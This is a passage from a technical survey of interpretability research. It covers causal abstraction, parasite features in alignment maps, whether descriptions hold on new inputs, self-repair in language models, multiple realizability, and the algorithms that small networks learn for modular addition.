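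A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal that favors it. For the vector in the first row, the signal must exceed 1.25 to make the answer C before the intervention, but only 0.75 afterwards. Tests with a signal weaker than 0.75 would show nothing unusual. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend trying an intervention in several and reporting how far the resulting activations are from normal ones.

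Grant and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty when training the alignment map. For each swap, the penalty is based on the difference between the altered vector and the average of normal vectors that have the intended values of the high-level variables. On the price task from the Alpaca study, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal ones without lowering IIA. But a hidden pathway may still be active even when the departures are smaller, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for identifying harmful departures.

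### Joining two unrelated directions

The dormant neuron in the toy network never varies on real inputs. *Parasite Features* shows that a swap can also work through a direction that the network uses for something else.

The paper introduces the idea with gender and number in English. A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The subject's gender should not affect the verb, so "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" should both take "is". But the model's activations probably differ by gender along some direction, and another direction probably controls the number of the verb. An alignment map that joins these two directions will create a parasite feature, which makes it look as though gender controls number.

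Linear maps are well suited to this because they can read along one direction and write along another. For a swap of one coordinate,

new activations = base + (source reading − base reading) × w

where the readings are taken along a direction r. With a rotation, w has to be the same as r. With other invertible linear maps, w can be any vector whose own reading along r is 1. If r is the gender direction and is perpendicular to the number direction, w can be the gender direction plus any multiple of the number direction.

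Suppose the gender reading is about −1 for men and +1 for women, the number reading is −2 for both, and the verb becomes plural when the number reading exceeds 1. Suppose also that w contains twice the number direction. Copying gender from a woman into a man raises the gender reading by about 2, which adds about 2 × 2 = 4 to the number reading. The number reading rises from −2 to about 2, so the verb becomes plural.

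The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives general conditions under which such a map exists:

- **Steering:** There is a direction along which readings above a threshold t always give one output and readings below −t always give the other.
- **Discrimination:** There is a direction along which one class of inputs always reads above some value c and the other class below −c.
- **Separation:** The two directions do not lie on the same line, and gap/spread is greater than (max + t)/(2c).

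Here "gap" is the smallest distance between t and the size of any normal steering reading, and "max" is the largest size of a normal steering reading. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminating direction between two inputs of the same class. If all three conditions hold, some invertible linear map makes every swap succeed, even if the two directions are unrelated.

The separation condition ensures that one multiplier works for all swaps. A swap between classes must move the steering reading far enough to cross the threshold from any starting point, a distance of up to max + t. A swap within a class must move it by less than the gap, so that the answer stays the same. In the example, if the gender readings are between 0.9 and 1.1 in size, then c = 0.9, spread = 0.2, t = 1, max = 2 and gap = 1. The condition holds because 1/0.2 = 5 is greater than 3/1.8 ≈ 1.7, and any multiplier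 between these two numbers works.

The proof also assumes that the network already gives the proposed algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, because a swap within a class only preserves the existing answer. A model that adds correctly satisfies this assumption for the carry, but no competent model satisfies it for gender and number. In the gender experiment, the researchers therefore trained swaps between subjects of the same gender to change nothing.

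A second theorem covers rotations, which cannot amplify a difference. Its conditions are stricter and include c > max + t, so the two classes must differ more along the discriminating direction than the steering readings normally vary. This makes parasite features harder to find with rotations but does not rule them out.

### Gender and number in Pythia-1b

The researchers tested this in Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, and swapped one of those coordinates. This allows only slightly more freedom than DAS with a plain rotation. They trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others.

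Swapping the subject's gender with the new maps strongly affected the verb's number, more than swapping it with rotations alone. The new maps also did better in Qwen2-1.5b. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did about as well, which might mean that the rotations found parasite features too, though the paper leaves this open.

Another example comes from Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that describe either food or entertainment in positive or negative words. Swapping the topic changed the model's judgment of the sentiment. On average, it multiplied the probability of the intended label relative to the other by about 37, even though the adjectives were just as positive or negative as before.

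These features show that a successful swap on held-out sentences is weak evidence when the alignment map has this much freedom, though they do no harm by themselves because nobody would propose them as explanations. A parasite feature can also be hard to detect from the activations. Its steering direction may be active on normal inputs, so the altered activations may resemble those of another ordinary sentence. The dormant direction of Makelov and colleagues, by contrast, requires values that no input produces.

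### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

The carry in two-digit addition is a more serious case because a network could plausibly use it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark found at most a faint sign of the carry in Llama 3.1 8B with plain DAS. With the slightly more flexible maps, swapping the carry raised or lowered the answer by 10.

To find out whether this was a parasite feature, the researchers examined the plane formed by the two coordinates of the linear map. They picked points across the plane, moved the activations for a random test problem to each point, and recorded how the answer changed. The problems with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer did not change. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when the activations moved along the other diagonal. The plane for gender and number looked the same.

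As a control, they repeated the procedure for ordinary number agreement, where singular and plural subjects do require different verbs. Here the singular sentences lay in the region that gives singular verbs, and the plural sentences in the region that gives plural verbs. The same direction could both separate the inputs and control the output.

The position of the clusters is better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals, because stretching the plane changes angles but doesn't move a cluster from one region to another.

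A further test suggests that this use of the carry is not specific to 10. The researchers trained maps in which the carry should change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead. Each map succeeded in at least 96.6 percent of cases, although no method of addition would use a carry that way.

Finally, they removed the two-dimensional subspace from the model's activations. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 percent to 98.8 percent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces instead left accuracy at 99.12 percent on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. So although swapping the subspace is enough to control the answer, Llama can add almost as well without it.

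The researchers caution that a small drop in accuracy does not prove that the subspace is unused, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. They also point out that Llama may still compute a carry and store it in a non-linear form. The experiments are therefore evidence against Llama using this particular subspace, but not against it computing a carry.

### What makes a pathway the network's own

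In the loosest sense, a pathway belongs to a network if the network's weights let signals pass through it. By this standard, every successful swap uses one of the network's own pathways. The standard is adequate if the aim is only to control the output, since swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 controls the toy network's output just as well as swapping h3 does.

An explanation of how the network normally computes its answers must meet a stricter standard. Activity along the pathway must vary between ordinary inputs, and that variation must affect the output. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream seems to meet this standard. The subspace for the carry does not, because the direction that varies between inputs is different from the one that affects the answer.

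Even this standard depends on the choice of units. The plane test gives different results for the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in two planes that both contain it. In the plane of h1 and h2, ordinary inputs differ along h1 but only h2 affects the output, so the direction looks like a parasite. In the plane of d1 and d3, each ordinary input lies exactly where the output equals that input, so the direction looks faithful. Anyone making a claim about the network's own pathway therefore has to specify which parts are held fixed and why they count as separate parts.

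The division into heads, MLPs and the residual stream is a sensible starting point for language models. Researchers can use it to check a direction in an MLP by swapping the whole MLP, or by replacing its weights with random ones and repeating the search. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no other route carries information past the swap at that word, and then checking which components write to the direction and read from it. In their experiments, the heads that signal name position wrote to the direction the researchers found. This evidence doesn't come from the outputs that DAS was trained to produce.

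Parasite features can also occur in the residual stream, where the researchers found both the gender and the carry examples. One check is to look for neurons that a swap activates but ordinary inputs do not, though a swap that uses a direction the network already uses might pass. Another is to run the same search for a hypothesis that is almost certainly false, with the same kind of map and the same amount of training. For example, if a carry that adds 7 scores as well as one that adds 10, the score for 10 is not evidence that the model carries the one.

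## Whether the description holds on new inputs

The equality circuit fits the hand-built network when the objects are 0 or 1 but fails for larger numbers, so the claim is true only if it specifies the input domain. A puzzle posted on the online forum LessWrong suggests that specifying the domain is sometimes not enough.

### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a system with two inputs, X1 and X2, and three further variables:

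- X3 copies X1
- X4 copies X2
- X5, the output, copies X3

X2 affects only X4, which affects nothing, so X1 alone determines the output. Suppose that only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The proposed high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The state map takes Y1 from X2 (the input that doesn't affect the output), Y2 from X3 and Y3 from X5, and the intervention map pairs "set X3" with "set Y2".

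The chain passes the test. If the input is (0, 0) and we set X3 to 1, the output is 1, and the state map gives 0, 1, 1 for the chain's variables. Running the chain with Y1 at 0 and Y2 fixed at 1 gives the same values. There are six cases in total, because for each of the two inputs we can leave Y2 alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, and the two models agree in all of them. But someone who trusted the chain and its map would conclude that X2 drives the output, and would predict 0 for the input (1, 0), when the output is actually 1.

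The chain passes partly because the test intervenes only on Y2. Suppose we could also copy X2 alone from (1, 1) into (0, 0). The chain predicts that the output would change to 1, but the output would stay at 0. The post allows readers to treat the two inputs as a single variable with the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), which rules out this swap. But "the value of X1" and "the value of X2" are then the same function of that variable, so the state map no longer singles out X2. The mistake is then in how the researcher labels Y1.

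When two features inside a trained network always occur together in the data, researchers can often overwrite just one of them. Doing so may reveal which feature the network uses, but the new combination might also activate a hidden pathway.

### Stating the input domain

One commenter on the puzzle replies that every causal description depends on assumptions about the inputs, and supports this with a construction that works for any network. Given a network, a description that fits it, and a list of inputs numbered 1 to n, one can build a second network that also receives each input's number. The second network computes the same values as the first when the number is at most n, and otherwise adds 1 to all of them. The description fits both networks on the original list but fails for the second on an input numbered n + 1. Without further assumptions, then, a description's fit on a finite list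 of inputs doesn't guarantee that it fits others. The puzzle's author agrees, and thinks researchers should work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

Training can produce networks that change their behavior in this way. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets. A model could label the training data perfectly by checking either that there were as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar kinds of sequences. The researchers then tested them on sequences such as ")(", which have as many opening as closing brackets but are not properly nested. Some models counted and others checked the nesting, but a few answered "true" whenever the first bracket was an opening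 one. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar sequences, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar data.

Another commenter defends descriptions that hold only for a narrow set of inputs, since networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. Such a description should state its conditions, which in the puzzle means adding "X1 = X2". The author answers that this condition makes the chain's predictions correct but doesn't make the chain a good explanation, even on the two permitted inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses data to look for the conditions under which a description holds.

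This seems right. On the input (0, 0), changing X1 alone would change the output and changing X2 alone would not, whether or not the resulting inputs ever occur. So "X2 drives the output" is false inside the domain as well. For the hand-built network, by contrast, stating the domain makes the whole claim correct, because on inputs of 0 and 1 the circuit also correctly shows which neurons carry which relation.

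Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a more realistic version of the problem. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine "el". Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that a particular neuron causes the model to write "el". If the neuron responds to doctors, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it responds to men, it only expresses the person's gender. Both interpretations fit the training data equally well. Lee and colleagues conclude that the only way to decide between them is to test new inputs for which the two interpretations predict different results, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

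### Control and explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues think the control that their minimal notion of implementation provides is all one could ask for when explaining a single fixed behavior of a single system at one moment. But they say researchers are almost never in this situation, for three reasons:

- People observe only a small sample of what a system does, and they want to know what it would do elsewhere.
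- They want to predict how the system will behave after further training.
- A task usually covers far more cases than anyone has listed, and often nobody has defined it precisely.

Their example is a child who succeeds at the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. We might suppose that the child follows the circuit, judging each pair and then comparing the judgments. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the circuit predicts that the child will succeed when arrows replace the faces as inputs A3 and A4, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. If the child failed, we would conclude that the original test hadn't measured the ability we had in mind, and that whatever corresponds to B2 represents sameness only within some limited domain, if at all.

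The prediction succeeds only if the system itself assigns the new objects to the right variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore expect a description to generalize only if the states that carry its variables are "native to how the system works". An alignment map that stores a table of answers for a finite list of inputs has no entry for a new object such as an arrow. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this may partly justify the preference for linear maps.

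It is hard to say which states are native without already knowing which ones generalize. Geiger and colleagues think this requires understanding how the system learns, which causal abstraction doesn't explain. Tests on new inputs can at least expose some foreign maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, testing on new names exposed one for the random language model.

### Predicting correct answers on changed inputs

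In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables located on familiar inputs help predict a model's mistakes on unfamiliar ones. They used five tasks and mainly one language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model had to pick out the name that appears only once, judge whether a price lies between two limits, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they changed the inputs in two ways that should not affect the correct procedure but lowered the model's accuracy.

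Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses swaps in a new way:

1. Use DAS on familiar inputs to find a subspace for each variable in the high-level model.
2. Run the model on a new input and record its activations in that subspace.
3. Copy them into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
4. Check how reliably these runs give the answers that the high-level model predicts. The more reliable they are, the more likely it is that the model answers the new input correctly.

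Suppose the familiar price questions are in dollars and the new one is in pounds. We copy the subspace's value for "above the lower limit" from the new question into a familiar one, where the high-level model predicts that this will change the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the subspace probably doesn't carry the variable on the new input, so the network may be answering that question in some other way.

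Huang and colleagues compared this method with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives its own answer. The other uses a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

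| Change to the inputs | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese instead of English names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| Different example cities in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Extra exam option: "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
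| Rephrased question about a book passage | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and it scored 13.84 percent higher on average than earlier methods. Many features predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but only a few still did on changed ones, and these were mostly features that affected the model's answer. For example, the probe's score on the name task fell from 0.82 on familiar inputs to 0.44, worse than guessing, when the researchers rephrased the prompt.

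The advantage was smallest where the high-level model was least complete. On familiar exam questions, confidence scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation about 0.79. Huang and colleagues point out that questions about law and algebra share little besides the multiple-choice format, so the high-level model leaves out most of what determines the answer.

Subspaces with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this did not hold when IIA was close to 100 percent. Some early-layer subspaces had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model easily computes the variables they encode whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the subspace that better predicts the model's behavior when two have a similar IIA.

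These results support the idea that DAS finds something the model also uses on inputs outside the search. But counterfactual simulation predicts only whether the model's answer will be right, and the researcher must first run the model on the new input to get the activations. It tests whether the located variable is still in place. In the example of the child, by contrast, the circuit alone predicts the answer before anyone shows the child an arrow.

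### Subspaces and features that do not transfer

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied the same methods to code. Two language models wrote programs and then judged with a single yes or no whether each program was correct. The researchers used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace that controls this verdict, and tried to use the subspace to predict whether the verdict was right.

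For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the subspace helped when the programming language changed between Python, C++ and Java. A probe on the subspace scored 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a probe on all the activations and 0.64 for the model's confidence. Probes on random subspaces of the same size scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the result. However, the subspace probe scored only 0.49 when it was trained on competition problems and tested on practical programming tasks.

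For the other model, gpt-oss-20b, the subspaces gave no significant advantage in either setting. In layers 17 to 21, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict 91 to 95 percent of the time, but the subspace predicted behavior under a change of language no better than random subspaces did. Two earlier layers gave better predictions, although swaps there produced the intended verdict only 54 to 64 percent of the time.

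This does not show that the verdict moved to a different subspace. As Campos and colleagues acknowledge, a subspace can control a verdict without containing information about whether the verdict is right. Testing whether the description itself transfers would require repeating the swaps on programs in the new language and measuring the IIA there.

Other findings concern the location more directly. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers found in a model's activations on chat conversations but that failed to generalize to ordinary web text. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that the set of components a search selects can change substantially if researchers replace their examples with equivalent ones.

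The same component can also matter to different degrees on familiar and new inputs. Li and colleagues tested this in their bracket models by forcing every attention head to spread its attention evenly over the sequence. Accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6 percent on average, but behavior on new ones often changed considerably. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The models may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar sequences. A test on familiar inputs can therefore miss a component that is important on new ones.

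### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, trace many such failures to claims that go beyond their evidence. They use Pearl's distinction between three kinds of causal question and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

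| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations in a layer predict refusal | One can decode refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where an attack succeeded, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

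In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* considers most counterfactual claims unverifiable in current studies. This is clearly a problem in medicine, because nobody can give a patient a drug and also see how the same patient would have done without it. It seems less serious for a network, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed. Predicting what happens on prompts that nobody has run is harder. One version of the paper's abstract treats "predictions of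 behaviour on unseen examples" as counterfactuals, but answering a counterfactual question about one prompt doesn't settle what happens on another.

Joshi and colleagues say that a researcher needs a model of the underlying structure to generalize from one prompt to others. High-level models are meant to provide this, but the available data limit which one a researcher can identify. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same, so that someone needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, a researcher can't distinguish the puzzle's two inputs without varying one independently of the other.

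### Evidence or part of being correct

If a researcher claims only that the circuit describes the hand-built network on inputs of 0 and 1, the circuit's failure on larger numbers doesn't affect whether the claim is true. But a claim that a network solves the equality task by following the circuit also covers objects that nobody has tried, so a failure on those objects would make the claim false as stated.

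For a claim about which variable causes the result on a particular input, however, success on new inputs is only evidence. In the puzzle, X3 copies X1 whether or not the input (1, 0) ever occurs, so the chain's map was wrong before anyone showed the system that input. Showing it the input reveals the mistake, but an intervention on X2 alone could also have revealed it.

The same is true of predictions about further training. Training changes the weights, so a description that is correct now may not fit the network later. It would still be correct about the current network, but of little use to someone who wants to know how the network will develop. It therefore makes sense for Geiger and colleagues to treat such predictions as a requirement for good explanations but not for implementation.

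A component can also predict a network's behavior without helping to produce it. In Li and colleagues' bracket models, some attention heads tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads did this on familiar sequences were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new ones. But in models with the most common type of these heads, forcing the attention to be even made the models follow the rule more often, so the heads had been making them follow it less. Li and colleagues accept this because they aim to predict behavior, whatever role the heads play. Prediction isn't enough for causal abstraction, because the variables in a high-level model are supposed to produce the output.

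Predictions are better evidence when they follow from the description itself and rival descriptions predict something else. The two accounts of the puzzle make different predictions for the input (1, 0), and the string ")(" distinguishes counting from nesting. Testing more inputs on which X1 equals X2 would provide no further evidence for either variable.

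## Many realizations of one variable and one algorithm

In the hand-built network, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) of H1 and H2 both realize the value "first pair different". Philosophers call this multiple realizability. They have argued since the 1960s about what it means for how high-level and low-level explanations relate.

### The argument against reduction

Hilary Putnam (1967) and Jerry Fodor (1974) used multiple realizability to argue that sciences such as psychology cannot be reduced to physics. Pain may be one kind of physical state in humans and another in octopuses, and money may be dollars, checks or shell beads. Restating a law about money in physical terms would mean replacing "money" with a list of things that have nothing physical in common. Fodor called such lists "wildly disjunctive" and denied that a statement containing one could be a law of physics. Their claim was about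 kinds of events, and neither philosopher denied that each payment is a physical event.

Jaegwon Kim used the premise to argue against them in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample someone has tested was jadeite, the tests provide no evidence about nephrite, so they don't support a law about jade. If the realizers of pain differ as much in what they cause, there are no general laws about pain either, only separate laws for each realizer.

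Elliott Sober (1999) accepted that realizers vary but denied that this makes low-level explanations worse. In his example, cigarettes may contain different carcinogens, and the particular carcinogen explains the cancer in any given smoker. This explanation may contain more detail than people want, but Sober considered the level of detail a matter of taste.

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, replies that Sober considers single cases, whereas Putnam and Fodor meant kinds. Smoking accounts for most cases of lung cancer in a population, but a single carcinogen accounts for only some of them, so the more detailed explanation covers too few cases. Listing all the carcinogens doesn't solve the problem, because it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on a list, and the list doesn't explain why different causes have the same effect.

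Ross also points out that the unifying cause need not be at a higher level. Somewhere between 75 and 300 gene mutations can cause retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, and no higher-level variable unifies them as smoking unifies the carcinogens. But they all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, and this shared later step explains the disease in general.

These positions have different implications for a variable whose realizers differ in effect, such as total cholesterol:

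- Putnam and Fodor's argument doesn't protect it, because they defend high-level kinds for the regularities that their realizers share.
- On Kim's view, results from diets that raise HDL are no guide to diets that raise LDL, so we need a separate law for each.
- Sober would allow an explanation in terms of LDL and HDL for any patient, and here nothing less detailed gives the right answer.
- By Ross's standard, total cholesterol gives too little control over heart disease, and we should look for a variable that gives more.

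None of them gives a reason to keep total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. They differ more over variables like B1, whose realizers all have the same effect. Kim's objection doesn't apply to B1, because H1 and H2 have identical outgoing weights, so what we learn by testing (1, 0) also holds for (0, 1). Ross could add that both states lead to the same later step, a difference d1 of 1. Sober could still say that on any single run the activations explain the output at least as well as B1 does.

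Several states of one neural network can realize the same value of a variable, and several networks can implement the same algorithm. Several algorithms can also describe the same network.

### When another component makes up for a loss

Different activations of the same neurons realize B1. A value can also depend on one component in ordinary runs and on another when the first is missing. Researchers discovered this when they ablated (deleted or overwrote) parts of language models and the output changed less than expected.

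McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied the language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts about facts. They first measured each layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the most likely next word. They then measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts and letting the change spread through the later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because damage to one layer can disrupt others. After the replacement, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

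One suggested cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small causal model. A component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f. The second component, f, is 0 when x equals u, and otherwise it is u. On every ordinary run, the output therefore gets its whole value from x. But if we set x to 0, f becomes u and the output stays the same, so we might conclude that x doesn't matter.

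Self-repair need not prevent causal analysis, even though the function seems to move whenever someone intervenes, because the model above has a simple correct description. Let the high-level variable V be x + f, and let its group contain both components. The value 5 then has the realizers (5, 0) in ordinary runs and (0, 5) after we ablate x. Every pair that adds up to 5 gives an output of 5, so "the output copies V" meets the consistency condition. It fails only if we assign V to x alone.

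### Finding the backups

The whole group can be hard to find, because a backup that does nothing in ordinary runs looks like an irrelevant component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup and an irrelevant component can be identical in every measurement of a single component in the intact network, including its activation and the effect of ablating it alone.

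The main example is GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablating the three main name movers lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Ablating these backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head with the three name movers in place and again without them, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to about 40 percent when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the growth is specific to the name movers and not a general response to damage.

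### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are often components that were already working against the ablated one. Ablation removes something for them to oppose, and this looks like repair. An example with invented numbers shows why a single ablation cannot tell the two apart:

| Main component | A backup adds | A counterweight adds |
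|---|---|---|
| 10 (normal) | 0 | −7 |
| 5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 0 (ablated) | 7 | 0 |

The output falls by 3 in both cases, from 10 to 7 with the backup and from 3 to 0 with the counterweight. The second component's contribution also rises by 7 in both, so only the middle row distinguishes them.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed activations gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for a statement to the value for its opposite. The contribution of a later component r roughly followed a straight line:

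contribution of r = own + γ × λ

Here λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The constant "own" is what r contributes independently of the main neurons, and γ measures how strongly r responds to them. Of 81 components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, γ was negative, which makes them counterweights.

On the Mary and John task, the line fit seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backups reported for this task were already active in the intact model. If so, the completely dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof is an extreme case. But most of this evidence comes from one task, and the researchers selected components that write words related to truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

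The same scale shows a problem with setting neurons to zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. The halfway point is 3, so an activation of 0 corresponds to λ = −3. Setting the neuron to zero therefore reverses the signal and triples its strength instead of removing it. Copying the activation from the false statement always gives λ = −1, which is one reason to prefer swaps.

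But swaps don't solve the problem of missing backups. In the model with x and f, copying x from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 gives x = 5 and f = 1, so the output is 6 instead of 5. A failed swap may therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the group is incomplete. A researcher has to intervene on several components together to find out which.

### The clock and the pizza

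Researchers often study whether different networks learn the same algorithm by training them on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually placed the numbers around a circle, as earlier work had found, but Zhong and colleagues argued that the networks used the circle in different ways.

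The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the result. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. If w is the angle between neighboring numbers, this point is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in brackets is the direction of half the sum, so the line from the center through the midpoint gives the answer. The first factor determines how far the midpoint is from the center, and it depends on the difference between the numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies toward 2, at 0.87 of the radius. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm gives the same result for both pairs even though their sums are 8 and 10.

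Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. One network was right 32.8 percent of the time with a single circle and 91.4 percent with three.

This network had constant attention, which cannot multiply its inputs as the clock algorithm requires. Its score for the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers, as it would under the pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the pizza formula explained over 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. The scores of a network with ordinary attention depended much less on the difference, so they classified that network as using the clock algorithm.

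### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

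The networks do something similar but less exact. Each circle's neurons respond to a set of answers that are close together on that circle. Different circles arrange the numbers differently, so their neurons respond to different sets, and the right answer is the one that all the circles support. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and the trained networks followed this pattern. In many networks without attention, the researchers could replace every neuron with a simple sum of waves and keep 100 percent accuracy. Later layers of networks with attention needed more complicated waves.

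In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the first layer of neurons after attention, the supposed clock had the same disc-shaped arrangement of inputs as the pizza, with two directions accounting for over 99 percent of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

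The two networks' scores still depend to different degrees on the difference between the numbers. Whether the networks follow the same algorithm depends on how detailed the high-level model is. A model with one variable per circle, representing the set of answers that the circle supports, might fit both networks, but a model that also specifies how attention combines the two numbers might fit only one of them. A model that computes the answer in one step fits every network that solves the task, so sharing an algorithm means little unless the algorithm specifies something about how the answer is computed.

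### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* offers a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm before anyone knows what it is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, the method compares samples:

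1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't seem to matter for the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variants than to the other network.

The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variants, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, as expected if both samples came from the same algorithm.

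The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. The researchers wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high, while comparisons between a sorting algorithm and a duplicate-finding one averaged 0.01. Comparisons among the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

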